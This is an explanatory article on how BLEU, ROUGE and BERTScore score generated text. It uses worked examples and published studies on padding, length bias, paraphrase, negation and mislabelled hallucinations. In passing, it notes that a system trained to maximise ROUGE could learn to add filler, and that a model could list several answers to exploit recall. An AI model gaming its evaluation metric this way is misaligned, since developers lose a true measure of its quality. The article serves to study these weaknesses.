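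Paraphrasing the reference changed which n-grams matched. For the system that human raters ranked first, the 4-gram that most often matched the official reference was the German for ", he said.", with 28 matches. With the paraphrased reference, the most frequent matches included "Wheeling, West Virginia" and the German for "7.5 magnitude earthquake", with three each. Stock phrases stopped matching because the linguists had reworded them, while names and figures, which are hard to reword, still matched. This made BLEU a better measure of content, although it counted matches more crudely.

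This also explains why adding the paraphrases to the ordinary references had no effect. The paraphrases matched few word sequences, and most of those sequences already matched the ordinary references. The stock phrases still made up most of the matches in the combined set.

An increase in tau from 0.72 to 0.79 means that about 8 more of the 231 pairs of systems were ranked in the right order. This small gain is meaningful because some systems were much worse than others, which made many of the other pairs easy to order. The gain was clearer among the best systems. Facebook's entry, which human raters ranked first, came sixth of the top seven under the official reference, with 43.6 points against 46.0 for the leader. It came first with the paraphrased reference. For the previous year's competition, tau rose from 0.75 to 0.91.

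Freitag and colleagues also compared three systems of their own, two of which used extra German text to sound more natural. Human raters preferred those two, but the other system had the highest BLEU score against the official reference. Scores against the paraphrased reference matched the human ranking, at 12.5, 12.7 and 12.9. These gaps are tiny, so this is weaker evidence than the ranking of the 22 systems. A follow-up paper, *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2020), confirmed that scores against paraphrased references agree better with human judgment. It also found that developers could build significantly better systems by using these references during development.

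Human raters scored the paraphrases slightly lower for accuracy than the official translations, at 81.8 out of 100 against 85.3, so the reference rated most accurate was not the most useful one for BLEU. Freitag and colleagues suspect that part of the gap in ratings exists because a freer translation is harder to check against the original.

Linguists have to write the paraphrased references, and BLEU scores for excellent systems drop from the forties to about 15, so they aren't comparable with older results. Single sentences will also score zero more often because there are so few matches. Paraphrased references make BLEU fairer between literal and natural systems over a whole test set, but BLEU still doesn't recognise a rewording.

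### Splitting a sentence in two

Text simplification is a harsher test of BLEU than translation because its purpose is to change the wording. A common way to simplify a long sentence is to split it, so the sentence about the committee could become *the committee rejected the proposal. the costs were too high*. If we count the full stop as a word, this version scores 0.702. It keeps both the decision and the reason but scores lower than B, which reverses the decision. The full stop is in the middle of the sentence, so it breaks one more 4-gram than *accepted*, which is near the beginning.

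Sulem, Abend and Rappoport (2018), in *BLEU is Not Suitable for the Evaluation of Text Simplification*, found the same problem in real data. Four annotators split 359 sentences wherever they could without harming grammar or meaning. On the 70 sentences that also had human ratings, their versions averaged a BLEU score of 73.03 against eight standard references. The unchanged original sentences scored 94.63. The reference writers had simplified words but had not split sentences, so the originals matched the references more closely than the split versions did.

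The raters saw much less difference in quality. For preserving the meaning, they gave the split sentences 4.70 out of 5 and the unchanged originals 5.00. For grammar, the scores were 4.43 and 4.80. When Sulem and colleagues ranked 12 sets of output, higher BLEU scores correlated with lower ratings for simplicity (−0.60 with one reference and −0.42 with eight).

Sulem and colleagues also tested BLEU using references that do contain splits, written by their own annotators, on six systems that specialise in splitting. BLEU still correlated negatively with simplicity, at −0.70, though six systems are too few for that figure to be reliable. Across individual sentences, the correlation was weakly positive, at 0.17. Even at that level, BLEU tracked ratings of grammar, meaning and simplicity less well than a count of the characters changed from the original, which needs no references. Two people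 can split a sentence at different points and fill the gap with different words, so even references that contain splits may not match a good answer.

Some researchers followed this advice. *MinWikiSplit* (2019) introduced a collection of split sentences and left out BLEU because of these findings, although earlier work on the task had commonly reported it.

### BLEU in recent translation evaluations

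The systems in these studies are now out of date, and most new translation metrics are language models. BLEU still had the ninth-highest average agreement with human raters among 45 metrics in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025). The ratings covered 14 language pairs that had references, with about 20 translation systems for most pairs.

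BLEU scored 0.770 for agreement with human raters on which of two systems was better, where 1 is perfect. GPT-4.1, a language model that graded the translations without seeing a reference, scored 0.849, and COMET-22, a neural metric trained on earlier human ratings, scored 0.709. BLEU's accuracy in choosing the better of two translations of the same passage was 0.543, about level with COMET-22's 0.539 and above GPT-4.1's 0.489.

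Lavie and colleagues call the strength of the older metrics surprising and don't fully explain it. One reason is that the test had fewer, longer and harder passages than in earlier years, and more varied languages. Another is that some translation systems had been tuned to score well on neural metrics. When the organisers left out the systems likely to have been tuned this way, COMET-22 rose to 0.770 and BLEU stayed at 0.769. BLEU therefore seems to have beaten COMET-22 at ranking systems largely because few developers still optimise for BLEU.

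BLEU also still depends on its references. Its agreement with human raters was 0.151 lower for language pairs where the reference translation ranked well below the best machine translations than for pairs where the reference ranked first. GPT-4.1's agreement was only 0.030 lower. The title of the 2026 findings, "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", listed in Machine Translate's *WMT26* programme, suggests that this round has moved further towards using language models as judges.

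Lavie and colleagues also estimated how large a difference in BLEU scores must be to be significant. A lead of 0.87 points gives 80% confidence that the difference in BLEU is statistically significant, but a lead of 3.0 points is needed for the same confidence that human raters would also find a significant difference. Many published improvements are smaller than 3.0 points.

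## How ROUGE measures coverage, and why length matters

BLEU penalises short candidates instead of measuring recall, and empty words can cancel the penalty. ROUGE measures recall directly, but adding text to a candidate can never lower its recall. To address this, researchers first limited the length of summaries and later switched from recall to F1. Under F1, the same empty phrase can lower one candidate's score and raise another's.

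### Recall, F1 and word order

The basic measure in Lin's *ROUGE* (2004) is ROUGE-N, where N is the length of the n-grams:

ROUGE-N recall = matching n-grams / n-grams in the reference.

ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts bigrams. As in BLEU, a word that occurs three times in the reference can match at most three times. The fragment *the committee rejected the proposal* (C) matches five of the 11 words in the committee reference, so its ROUGE-1 recall is 5/11, or 0.455.

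For the F1 version, let m be the number of matching words and, as before, c and r the lengths of the candidate and the reference. Precision is then m/c, recall is m/r, and their harmonic mean simplifies to

F1 = 2m / (c + r).

For the fragment this is 10/16, or 0.625.

ROUGE-L accounts for word order by replacing m with the length of the longest common subsequence. This is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. In Lin's example, the reference is *police killed the gunman*. The candidate *police kill the gunman* has three of the four words in order and scores 0.75, while *the gunman kill police* has only two in order and scores 0.5. ROUGE-2 gives both candidates the same score because *the gunman* is the only matching bigram in each.

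ROUGE-L counts only one series of matching words, however. The candidate *the gunman police killed* contains both *the gunman* and *police killed*, but in the wrong order, so ROUGE-L credits only one of them and the score is again 0.5. ROUGE-1 ignores order and gives this candidate a perfect 1. Zmandar, El-Haj and Rayson (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Evaluation Metrics for Long-Document Financial Narrative Summarization*, swapped neighbouring words in summaries of company reports and found that ROUGE-1 never changed, while ROUGE-L fell 97.8% of the time.

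For summaries of several sentences, Lin compares each reference sentence with every candidate sentence and counts the reference words that appear in at least one of their common subsequences. An extra candidate sentence can raise this count but cannot lower it.

### Why early contests limited length

Recall divides the number of matches by the length of the reference, so adding text to the candidate can raise the score but never lower it. The padded fragment (D) has the same ROUGE-1 recall as the plain one, 0.455. A summariser that returned the whole article would probably score very well.

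Recall also doesn't fall when added words change the meaning. Kané and colleagues point out that a few negation words can reverse a summary's meaning and still leave it with a high ROUGE score. The sentence *the committee never rejected the proposal because the costs were too high* contains every word of the reference, so its recall is 1, and its F1 is 22/23, or 0.957.

In its early years, ROUGE was mostly safe from padding because the contests that used it limited the length of summaries. The main one was the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *DUC 2004* limited summaries of a single news article to 75 characters and summaries of about ten articles to 665. NIST cut off anything beyond the limit before scoring and gave no bonus for shorter summaries. It scored four of the five tasks by ROUGE alone. NIST's *DUC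 2005 Task, Documents for Summarization, and Measures* set a limit of 250 words and again gave no bonus for shorter summaries.

A length limit penalizes filler. The plain committee fragment is 35 characters long, counting spaces. If that were the limit, the padded version would end at *it is important to note that the co*, and its recall would drop from 0.455 to 0.091. E would lose its nearly empty ending and become identical to the fragment.

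But padding up to the limit still carries no penalty. If a system has no more useful content after 500 characters, filling the other 165 with common words won't lower its score and may add a few matches. NIST accepted this because it was modelling an application with a fixed space for the summary, where unused space is wasted. That makes sense for a box on a web page, but less so for readers who would prefer a shorter summary.

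Length limits fell out of use after 2015, when neural networks took over summarization and each system's summaries were as long as it had learned to make them. In *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?*, Sun, Shapira and colleagues (2019) trace the switch from recall to F1 to a 2016 paper by Nallapati and colleagues, who argued that recall favors longer summaries and that F1 solves the problem because it can penalize them. According to Sun and colleagues, other researchers adopted F1 without further discussion.

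### Three results from padding

The committee sentences show that F1 only partly solves the problem.

| Candidate | Words | Matching words | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, rewording | 10 | 2 | 0.182 | 0.190 | 0 |
| B, reversed decision | 11 | 10 | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0.800 |
| C, fragment | 5 | 5 | 0.455 | 0.625 | 0.571 |
| D, fragment with an empty opening | 11 | 5 | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.400 |
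| E, fragment with a nearly empty ending | 11 | 7 | 0.636 | 0.636 | 0.400 |

ROUGE-L gives the same F1 as ROUGE-1 for all five, because the matching words are already in the right order.

D and E each add six words to the fragment. D's opening, *it is important to note that*, leaves recall unchanged but lowers F1 from 0.625 to 0.455. The same six words raised BLEU by 17%. E's ending, *and the reasons given were many*, names no reason, but it raises both recall and F1 because it contains *the* and *were*, which the reference uses in *the costs were too high*. The ending lowers ROUGE-2 F1 to 0.400 because no pair of neighbouring words in it matches the reference.

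Padding can therefore raise a ROUGE score, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the version of ROUGE and on which empty words the writer adds. When a paper reports only "ROUGE" without naming the version, readers cannot tell which effect applies.

### When added words raise F1

We can work out exactly when padding pays. Suppose we add k words to a candidate and j of them produce new matches. F1 changes from 2m/(c + r) to 2(m + j)/(c + k + r). The new score is higher if

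(m + j)(c + r) > m(c + r + k),

which simplifies to

j/k > m/(c + r).

The right-hand side is half the original F1, so added words raise F1 when the share of them that match is more than half the original F1.

The fragment's F1 is 0.625, so the threshold is 0.3125. Two of the six words in E's ending match, a share of 0.333, which is just enough to raise the score to 0.636. None of the six words in D's opening match, so the score falls. If E's ending had one more unmatched word, the share would be 2/7, or 0.286, and the score would fall too.

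F1 can't exceed 1, so the threshold is never higher than one half. Padding raises the score if more than half of its words add new matches, and usually far fewer are needed. The threshold is lowest for the candidates with the lowest scores. For example, the phrase *and that was the end of the matter* is eight words long and adds nothing about the committee. The reference contains *the* three times, so the number of matches the phrase adds depends on how many of those the candidate has already used.

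| Candidate | Threshold | Share of the phrase that matches | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, rewording | 0.095 | 2/8 | 0.190 | 0.276 |
| C, fragment | 0.3125 | 1/8 | 0.625 | 0.500 |
| B, reversed decision | 0.455 | 0/8 | 0.909 | 0.667 |

The phrase raises the lowest score by almost half and lowers the other two. A system whose summaries score poorly can therefore raise its scores by adding common words or generic content, such as a remark about costs in a story about a budget. A system trained to maximise ROUGE could learn to do this without getting any better at finding the main points.

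Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved a matching result for classifiers, programs that decide whether each item belongs to a category. If a classifier's probabilities are accurate, it gets the best F1 by accepting every item with a probability of at least half that best F1. If it can't tell the items apart, it maximizes F1 by accepting all of them. Lipton and colleagues consider this undesirable when the category is rare, since nearly everything accepted will be wrong.

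A summariser that can't tell which sentences matter can apply this strategy by writing more. If a constant share p of the summary's words matched the reference, F1 would be 2pc/(c + r), which rises with every added word. In practice, the share falls as the summary gets longer, because the reference contains a limited number of copies of common words such as *the*. F1 should therefore rise with length at first and then decline.

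### Length and the ranking of summarisers

Sun and colleagues found this pattern in real summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, which four systems wrote at different lengths. One system copied the article's opening sentences, another picked sentences at random, a third picked the most central sentences, and the fourth was a neural network. For all four, ROUGE F1 rose steeply up to about 100 words and then declined slowly. The embedding similarity between an article's opening sentences and the reference summary also rose until the excerpt reached about 100 words, but then levelled off.

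They then compared 16 systems on the same articles, including neural systems from several recent papers. The systems' summaries averaged between 43 and 85 words, a range in which F1 still rises with length. Their ROUGE-1 F1 scores were between 0.31 and 0.41, so by the rule above an extra sentence would raise them if more than about a fifth of its words matched. Sentences picked at random scored 0.245 at 43 words and 0.296 at 85. Length alone therefore added five points on the usual scale of 0 to 100, half the gap between the best and worst of the 16 systems.

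To correct for this, Sun and colleagues divided each system's F1 by the F1 of randomly picked sentences of the same average length, which changed some rankings considerably.

| System | Average words | ROUGE-1 F1 | F1 divided by random F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three sentences of the article | 85 | 0.401 | 1.351 |
| Neural system that avoids repetition | 62 | 0.392 | 1.403 |
| Neural system that extracts sentences | 82 | 0.409 | 1.384 |
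| The same system with the sentences compressed | 43 | 0.362 | 1.473 |
| Central sentences, up to 70 words | 71 | 0.363 | 1.259 |
| Central sentences, up to 50 words | 50 | 0.345 | 1.331 |

Compressing the extracted sentences appeared to make the summaries worse, but after correcting for length, the compressed version ranked third of the 16. The first three sentences of the article, which had outscored many neural systems, made the longest summaries in the comparison and dropped from fourth place to eleventh. The two top systems stayed at the top, so their lead didn't come from length.

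Sun and colleagues note that correcting for length by dividing the scores may favor short summaries too much, because a short summary can beat random sentences of the same length more easily than a long one can. They also considered penalizing summaries whose length differs from the reference's, but this would assume that the reference has the ideal length.

Some of the advantage of longer summaries is deserved. Sun and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate excerpts of up to 50, 70, 90 and 110 words from the start of articles. Ratings for informativeness rose steadily from 4.13 to 5.22 out of 7, as expected, since each excerpt contained everything in the shorter ones. Ratings for verbosity showed no clear trend. A longer summary that says more should get a higher score for coverage, but a developer also needs to know whether the system has become better at choosing what to include or is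 just writing more.

### Repeating the question

News summaries are short, and the article limits what they can include. Answers to open questions are much less constrained and get lower ROUGE scores, so padding should raise their scores more often. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, tested this on ELI5, a collection of questions and paragraph-length answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". They had built a system that topped the public leaderboard and then asked what its score meant.

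For comparison, Krishna and colleagues made two sets of useless answers. One set repeated the question five times, and the other used an answer written for a different, randomly chosen question. The scores below are ROUGE-L on a scale of 0 to 100, using the best match among the reference answers. The references for the final test questions are secret, so they could score human answers only on the development questions.

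| Answer | Development questions | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Question repeated five times | 20.0 | 16.9 |
| Answer to a random other question | 16.2 | 15.5 |
| RAG, a system that looks up documents | 16.1 | 14.1 |
| BART + DPR, another such system | 18.5 | 17.4 |
| Krishna and colleagues' own system | 24.4 | 23.2 |
| Longest human answer | 21.2 | – |

Repeating the question beat both earlier systems on the development questions and one of them on the test questions. It also scored within about a point of the human answers.

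Padding can easily raise scores this low. At an F1 of 0.2, added words raise the score if more than one in ten of them match. Repetition can also help under ROUGE-L by letting more words match in order. If we write Lin's example, *the gunman police killed*, twice, then *police killed* from the first copy and *the gunman* from the second match all four reference words in order. ROUGE-L F1 rises from 0.5 to 0.667, while ROUGE-1 F1 falls from 1 to 0.667. This probably helped the repeated questions. On an F1 score that ignores word order, they got 16.6 on the development questions, less than either of the two earlier systems.

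The leading system's score was also misleading. It was three points higher than the score for the human answers, but people who compared the two directly preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14%, with ties in the rest. They said both were often fluent but one of them eventually wandered off topic. Krishna and colleagues attribute part of the system's high score to length. The system's answers averaged 187 words, against 59 in examples from another model, and cutting them short lowered their ROUGE-L.

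The human answers had some disadvantages in this comparison. Reddit users can read the existing answers before they post and may try to say something new, which reduces the overlap among the references. The people who compared the answers were mostly computer science students, who often didn't know the subject well enough to check the facts. Neither disadvantage explains why a repeated question scores nearly as high as an answer. Krishna and colleagues conclude that ROUGE-L isn't a meaningful way to evaluate long answers, because a question like "What causes traffic?" has so many different acceptable answers.

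### Correct answers marked as false

When the reference is very short, F1 has the opposite effect and penalizes answers for useful detail. This matters in research on hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. Researchers build detectors to spot hallucinations, for instance from signs that the model is uncertain. To test a detector, they need to know which answers are false, and many studies decide this with ROUGE. They label an answer a hallucination if its ROUGE-L F1 against the reference is below a cut-off, often 0.3 or 0.5.

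*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak et al., 2025) gives the example of a question about when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, with the reference "1813". A model answered, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." Only one of the answer's 12 words matches the reference, so its F1 is 2/13, or 0.154. That is below the cut-off of 0.3, so the answer is labelled a hallucination. Another model answered "23 episodes" where the reference was "24 episodes". Half of its words match, so its F1 is 0.5 and it counts as correct.

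If an answer of c words contains the whole r-word reference, its F1 is 2r/(c + r), which drops below 0.3 once the answer is more than about 5.7 times as long as the reference. A correct answer to a question with a one-word reference therefore fails the 0.3 threshold once it reaches six words. In the data from Janiak and colleagues, every answer of more than 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) scored below 0.3, whether or not it was true.

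One study compared ROUGE labels with those of an LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, on questions that people had typed into Google. Mistral 7B, a small open model, answered the questions under instructions to be as brief as possible. ROUGE labelled 7.8% of the answers correct and the judge 39.0%. When the instructions also included five examples of very short answers, the share labelled correct nearly tripled to 20.9% with ROUGE but fell slightly to 35.8% with the judge.

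Three people checked a sample of 200 answers. Only 40% of the answers ROUGE had labelled hallucinations were wrong, compared with 74% of those the judge had labelled hallucinations. Janiak and colleagues had chosen cases where ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so ROUGE's error rate is probably lower on ordinary answers.

Wrong labels also distort the comparison between detectors. Detectors are usually compared by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen false answer than to a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On Mistral's answers to the Google questions, a detector that only measured answer length scored 0.934 under ROUGE labels, higher than every real detector in the comparison, but 0.634 under the judge's labels. The AUROC for perplexity, a common measure of how improbable a model's words are under its own predictions,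 fell from 0.852 to 0.584. That is a 31% drop from the original score, though Janiak and colleagues report it as 45.9% because they divide by the lower score.

Some detectors did better under the judge's labels. For Llama 3.1 8B, another small open model, the perplexity detector's score rose from 0.733 to 0.789 on trivia questions. Length is still somewhat useful, since answers the judge labeled false also tended to be longer.

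Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, explain why answer length distorts detectors' scores so much. If labelling errors were random, they would push every detector's score towards 0.5 without favoring any of them. But ROUGE mislabels long answers in particular, and many detectors also rate long answers as more likely to be wrong. One common detector multiplies the probabilities of all the words in an answer, and since each is below 1, the product shrinks as the answer grows. The detector then appears to work because it agrees with labels that also depend on length.

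### Why a better cut-off isn't enough

A lower cut-off would fix the *Pride and Prejudice* example. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) looked for the best cut-off using 900 answers from three models, with each answer checked by a person for factual errors. The best cut-offs for ROUGE-L were between 0.03 and 0.07, roughly a tenth of the usual values, and the lowest was for the model with the longest answers.

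With a cut-off of 0.03, a 60-word answer passes if it contains the one word in a one-word reference. That lets through most correct answers but also many false ones. Among the 300 answers by the model with the longest answers, ROUGE-L wrongly flagged only 6 correct answers but missed 83 of the 153 false ones. Valjakka and colleagues measured agreement with the human labels using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even with the best cut-off for each model, kappa was only 0.40 to 0.48, compared with 0.81 between two people who labelled the same answers.

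Recall is better suited to short references. The answer about *Pride and Prejudice* has a recall of 1 however much detail surrounds the date. Santilli and colleagues had four people check each of 450 answers, and found that ROUGE-L recall agreed with their judgments better than ROUGE-L F1 did, though less well than language models used as judges. But an answer that lists 1811, 1812 and 1813 also has a recall of 1. Santilli and colleagues warn that a model can exploit this by giving several answers so that one matches.

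Extra detail can also mislead an LLM judge if its instructions treat the reference as complete. Valjakka and colleagues told OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to count anything the reference didn't support as a hallucination. On the longest answers, its kappa with the human labels was 0.02, but this rose to 0.62 when they told it to count only contradictions and false claims. As with padding, how much to penalize extra text depends on the task, and true details do no harm in an answer to a factual question.

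### What length limits and separate scores can fix

If all systems write to the same length, none can score higher by writing more. A length limit is useful when the application already has one, and Sun and colleagues' correction serves a similar purpose when it doesn't. Neither stops a system from filling the available space with words that are likely to match the reference.

Reporting precision and recall separately makes some padding visible. The plain fragment and the padded one both have a recall of 0.455, but the fragment's precision is 1 and the padded version's is 0.455. A developer who sees precision fall while recall stays the same can suspect the system has started adding filler. The nearly empty ending in E is harder to catch because it lowers precision to 0.636 but raises recall to the same figure, as a sentence with some real content might.

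Lin also tested leaving out common words such as *the*, *and* and *were* before scoring. In this case, that gives the fragment an F1 of 0.750 and E a lower F1 of 0.545, because *reasons*, *given* and *many* match nothing. Generic content words can still match, so a system could replace *the reasons given were many* with a guess about costs, a common reason for rejecting a proposal.

None of these measures helps with rewording or reversal. Ignoring common words leaves the faithful rewording (A) with no matches and a score of 0, while the reversed decision (B) scores 0.800, still the highest of the five. A 35-character limit lowers B's recall to 0.364, below the fragment's 0.455, but only because it cuts off the reason for the decision, which B had reported correctly. A's recall under the same limit is 0.091.

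A second reference helps A much more. Lin scores the candidate against each reference separately and takes the highest result. If we add *the members turned down the plan because it was too expensive*, nine of A's ten words match it, and A's ROUGE-1 F1 rises from 0.190 to 0.857. The other four scores stay the same. D's *it* appears in the new reference, but ROUGE doesn't pool references, so the match doesn't raise D's score. B still ranks first, at 0.909, but A now ranks above C, D and E, which it didn't under BLEU with the same two references.

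## How BERTScore matches words by meaning

The faithful rewording (A) scores well under BLEU and ROUGE only if a reference uses nearly the same words. BERTScore gives partial credit for related words, so *plan* can match *proposal* without a second reference. But it also gives partial credit to *accepted* for matching *rejected*, and to filler that has nothing to do with the committee.

### The calculation step by step

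BERTScore first splits both texts into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A language model then processes each text separately and produces a contextual embedding for every token. The metric is named after BERT, a 2018 language model, but Zhang and colleagues recommend a successor, RoBERTa-large, for English. Each of this model's 24 layers has its own set of embeddings. BERTScore uses those from layer 17 because embeddings from the intermediate layers agreed best with human ratings of translations.

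The next step is to compute the cosine similarity between every candidate token and every reference token. Each token keeps only its highest similarity, and the score averages these:

precision = average, over the candidate's tokens, of the highest similarity to any reference token

recall = average, over the reference's tokens, of the highest similarity to any candidate token.

F1 is again the harmonic mean of the two. Suppose the reference is *costs rose* and the candidate is *prices climbed sharply*, with these illustrative similarities:

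| | costs | rose |
|---|---|---|
| prices | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| climbed | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| sharply | 0.82 | 0.87 |

Precision is (0.92 + 0.94 + 0.87)/3 = 0.91, recall is (0.92 + 0.94)/2 = 0.93, and F1 is 0.92. BLEU and ROUGE would both give this candidate 0.

In the example, *climbed* and *sharply* both match *rose*. BLEU and ROUGE let each reference word count only once, but BERTScore has no such limit. MoverScore, a rival metric, distributes the matches across the two texts as a whole. Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods under the same conditions and found no consistent improvement from MoverScore's approach.

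BERTScore can also give rare words more weight. The weight of a word is −log(q), where q is the share of reference sentences that contain it. A word in every reference has a weight of 0, and a word in one of 1,000 references has a weight of 6.9. The weighting made little difference for translation, but for 12 image-captioning systems it raised the correlation between BERTScore recall and human judgments from 0.888 to 0.917. It should help with a reversal such as *accepted* for *rejected*, since both words are fairly rare, but less when the reversal depends on *not*, which is common and so gets little weight.

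### What rescaling changes

BERTScores usually fall in a narrow band near the top of the cosine scale. To make them easier to read, Zhang and colleagues put together a million random pairs of sentences for each language and model and averaged the pairs' scores to get a baseline b. The rescaled score is

(score − b) / (1 − b).

After rescaling, a random pair of sentences scores about 0, and an identical pair still scores 1. One German-to-English system in the reported results has a raw F1 of 0.943 and a rescaled F1 of 0.664, which implies that b, the raw score for two unrelated English sentences, is about 0.83.

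Rescaling doesn't change the order of any two candidates or the metric's correlation with human ratings, because every score goes through the same subtraction and division. But with a baseline of 0.83, it makes the gaps between scores almost six times as large. A fall from 0.95 to 0.93 is a 2% drop on the raw scale and a 17% drop on the rescaled one. To compare percentage drops across papers, readers need to know which scale each paper used.

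### Why the rewording gains and the reversal hardly loses

In the rewording (A), *plan* can match *proposal*, *turned* and *down* can match *rejected*, and *expensive* can match *costs* or *high*. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example from 560 German-to-English translations ranked by closeness to the reference. A translation with "Hungarian view" where the reference has "opinion in Hungary" ranked 23rd by human ratings, 96th by BERTScore and 465th by BLEU.

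The reversal (B) benefits from the same partial credit, because *accepted* and *rejected* have similar embeddings. It also benefits from averaging. If all the other words match perfectly, replacing one word in a sentence of n words lowers precision and recall by

(1 − s) / n,

where s is the similarity between the old word and the new one. If s is 0.90, B loses 0.1/11, or 0.009, and scores 0.991. To beat that, the words in A would need to match the reference almost perfectly, which even good synonyms don't. In a 100-word summary, the same reversal would cost 0.001.

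*SITAR* (2026), a paper on evaluating speech recognition, reports similarly small losses in four examples where a transcript omits one *not*, an error of one word in 19. The BERTScores are between 0.951 and 0.987. In one example about a meeting, the omission reverses whether the speaker will attend, and in another it reverses only whether the speaker is free for lunch. The first error is more serious but scores slightly higher, at 0.953 against 0.951.

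BERTScore has the same problem with numbers. In *FinNuE*, Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that two sentences score 0.97 when they differ only in whether revenue increased by 2% or 20%. "Revenue increased by 4%" scored higher against the same sentence with 40% (0.976) than against the one with 3.56% (0.964). They attribute this to how text is split into tokens. The figure 3.56 becomes three tokens, *3*, *.* and *56*, and none of them represents the whole amount, while 4 and 40 are one token each and match easily.

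Huang and colleagues then changed the numbers in thousands of sentences from company filings, financial news and social media. When they altered a number at random by different amounts, BERTScore ranked the smallest change closer to the original than the largest in 92% of cases. The figure was 83% for changes that followed set rules, such as shifting a date or adding a decimal. BERTScore is therefore somewhat sensitive to the size of a number. When they compared changes to two different sentences, accuracy on the rule-based changes was 48%, no better than guessing. That test is harsher than it looks because it measures change by subtraction, so raising a price from $1,000 to $1,010 counts as a bigger change than raising it from $2 to $9. A version of BERT with further training on financial documents did no better.

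### Why padding is cheap

If a token's embedding didn't depend on the rest of the text, adding words to a candidate couldn't lower recall. Each reference token would have more possible matches, so its highest similarity could only rise or stay the same.

Filler words can lower BERTScore precision, but not by much, because each one is still scored by its similarity to its best match in the reference. For unrelated English text, that similarity averages about 0.83. ROUGE counts a filler word that matches nothing as 0 in the average.

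As an illustration, take a candidate with a precision and recall of 0.90. We make it half as long again by adding tokens whose best matches average 0.84. The new precision is

(0.90 + 0.5 × 0.84) / 1.5 = 0.88.

Recall stays at 0.90, so F1 is about 0.89, a drop of 0.01 even though a third of the text is now filler. Under ROUGE, a candidate that started with the same figures would drop to 0.60 precision and 0.72 F1 if the added words matched nothing.

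With a baseline of 0.83, the rescaled BERTScore drops from 0.41 to 0.35. Rescaling makes the drop larger than it is on the raw scale, but any candidate that ranked below the padded text before rescaling still ranks below it.

Padding can also raise recall enough to offset a loss of precision. If precision fell from 0.90 to 0.88 but recall rose from 0.90 to 0.921, F1 would stay at 0.90. Added words on the same topic could raise recall by giving some reference tokens a slightly better match. Precision rises too if the added tokens match the reference better than the candidate's average token does.

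Extreme padding can lower F1 even as it raises recall. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2023) submitted whole news articles as their own summaries. Rescaled recall rose from 0.266 for the original summaries, which typically had three sentences, to 0.332 for the full articles. Precision fell from 0.181 to −0.177, which is lower than for random pairs of sentences, and F1 fell from 0.223 to 0.065. Undoing the rescaling with the English baseline of 0.83 gives a fall in F1 from about 0.868 to 0.841.

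### What changes because embeddings depend on context

Real embeddings depend on the rest of the text, so adding a sentence slightly changes the embeddings of the words already there. Recall can therefore fall if the change moves them away from the reference's embeddings.

Heavy repetition seems to change the embeddings a great deal. In *Pre-trained language models evaluating themselves*, Koch, Aßenmacher and Heumann (2022) compared each of 2,000 news texts with damaged copies of itself. In one test they repeated the end of a sentence, turning "in great form" into "in great form and in great form", up to as many times as the sentence had tokens. The rescaled BERTScore fell steadily to zero, the level of unrelated text. With fixed embeddings, the repetitions would not have lowered the score, because each copy would match the reference as well as the original phrase did. BLEU ended at around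 0.2 in the same test, so BERTScore penalized this kind of padding more heavily. Padding with a moderate amount of ordinary prose lowers BERTScore only a little.

Context also gives BERTScore its only information about word order. The matching step doesn't use a token's position in the sentence, so if embeddings didn't depend on context, any reordering of the reference would get a perfect score.

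Zhang and colleagues measured how much the embeddings help, using pairs of sentences that people had labelled as paraphrases or not. The first set contained pairs of questions from the question-and-answer website Quora that were either duplicates or merely related. The second, PAWS, contained pairs made by swapping words, such as *flights from New York to Florida* and *flights from Florida to New York*. The figures below are AUROCs, each giving the probability that a paraphrase pair scores higher than a non-paraphrase pair.

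| Metric | Ordinary Quora pairs | PAWS pairs |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.707 | 0.527 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.740 | 0.536 |
| CharacTER, which counts edits to characters | 0.698 | 0.650 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.761 | 0.685 |
| BERTScore F1 with rare words weighted | 0.777 | 0.693 |

Unlike BERTScore, BLEU and ROUGE-L fell almost to chance on the scrambled pairs. Zhang and colleagues call BERTScore's drop slight, but its score of 0.685 means that a false paraphrase outscores a true one nearly a third of the time. CharacTER, which uses no language model, started lower than BERTScore but lost less.

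A BERT model trained on ordinary Quora pairs did much worse on PAWS, scoring 0.351, so it usually rated false paraphrases above real ones. Adding PAWS pairs to the training raised its score to 0.831. A model like BERT can evidently learn to use word order for this task, but BERTScore's matching uses it only partly.

Later results are mixed. When Koch and colleagues shuffled texts until the order was practically random, the rescaled BERTScore was still above 0.2, while BLEU was almost zero. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) tested whether BERTScore could separate valid outputs from corrupted ones in several languages. With some underlying models, it did no better than guessing. The paper suggests that the scores depend more on which tokens are present than on how they are arranged.

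### Which errors it misses

The early studies of BERTScore tested translation systems and summarisers that are now out of date. These studies are still useful because they damaged texts in known ways, and because some researchers still compute BERTScore with the same language models. In 2025, for example, Huang and colleagues used the original BERT, which they describe as the most common choice.

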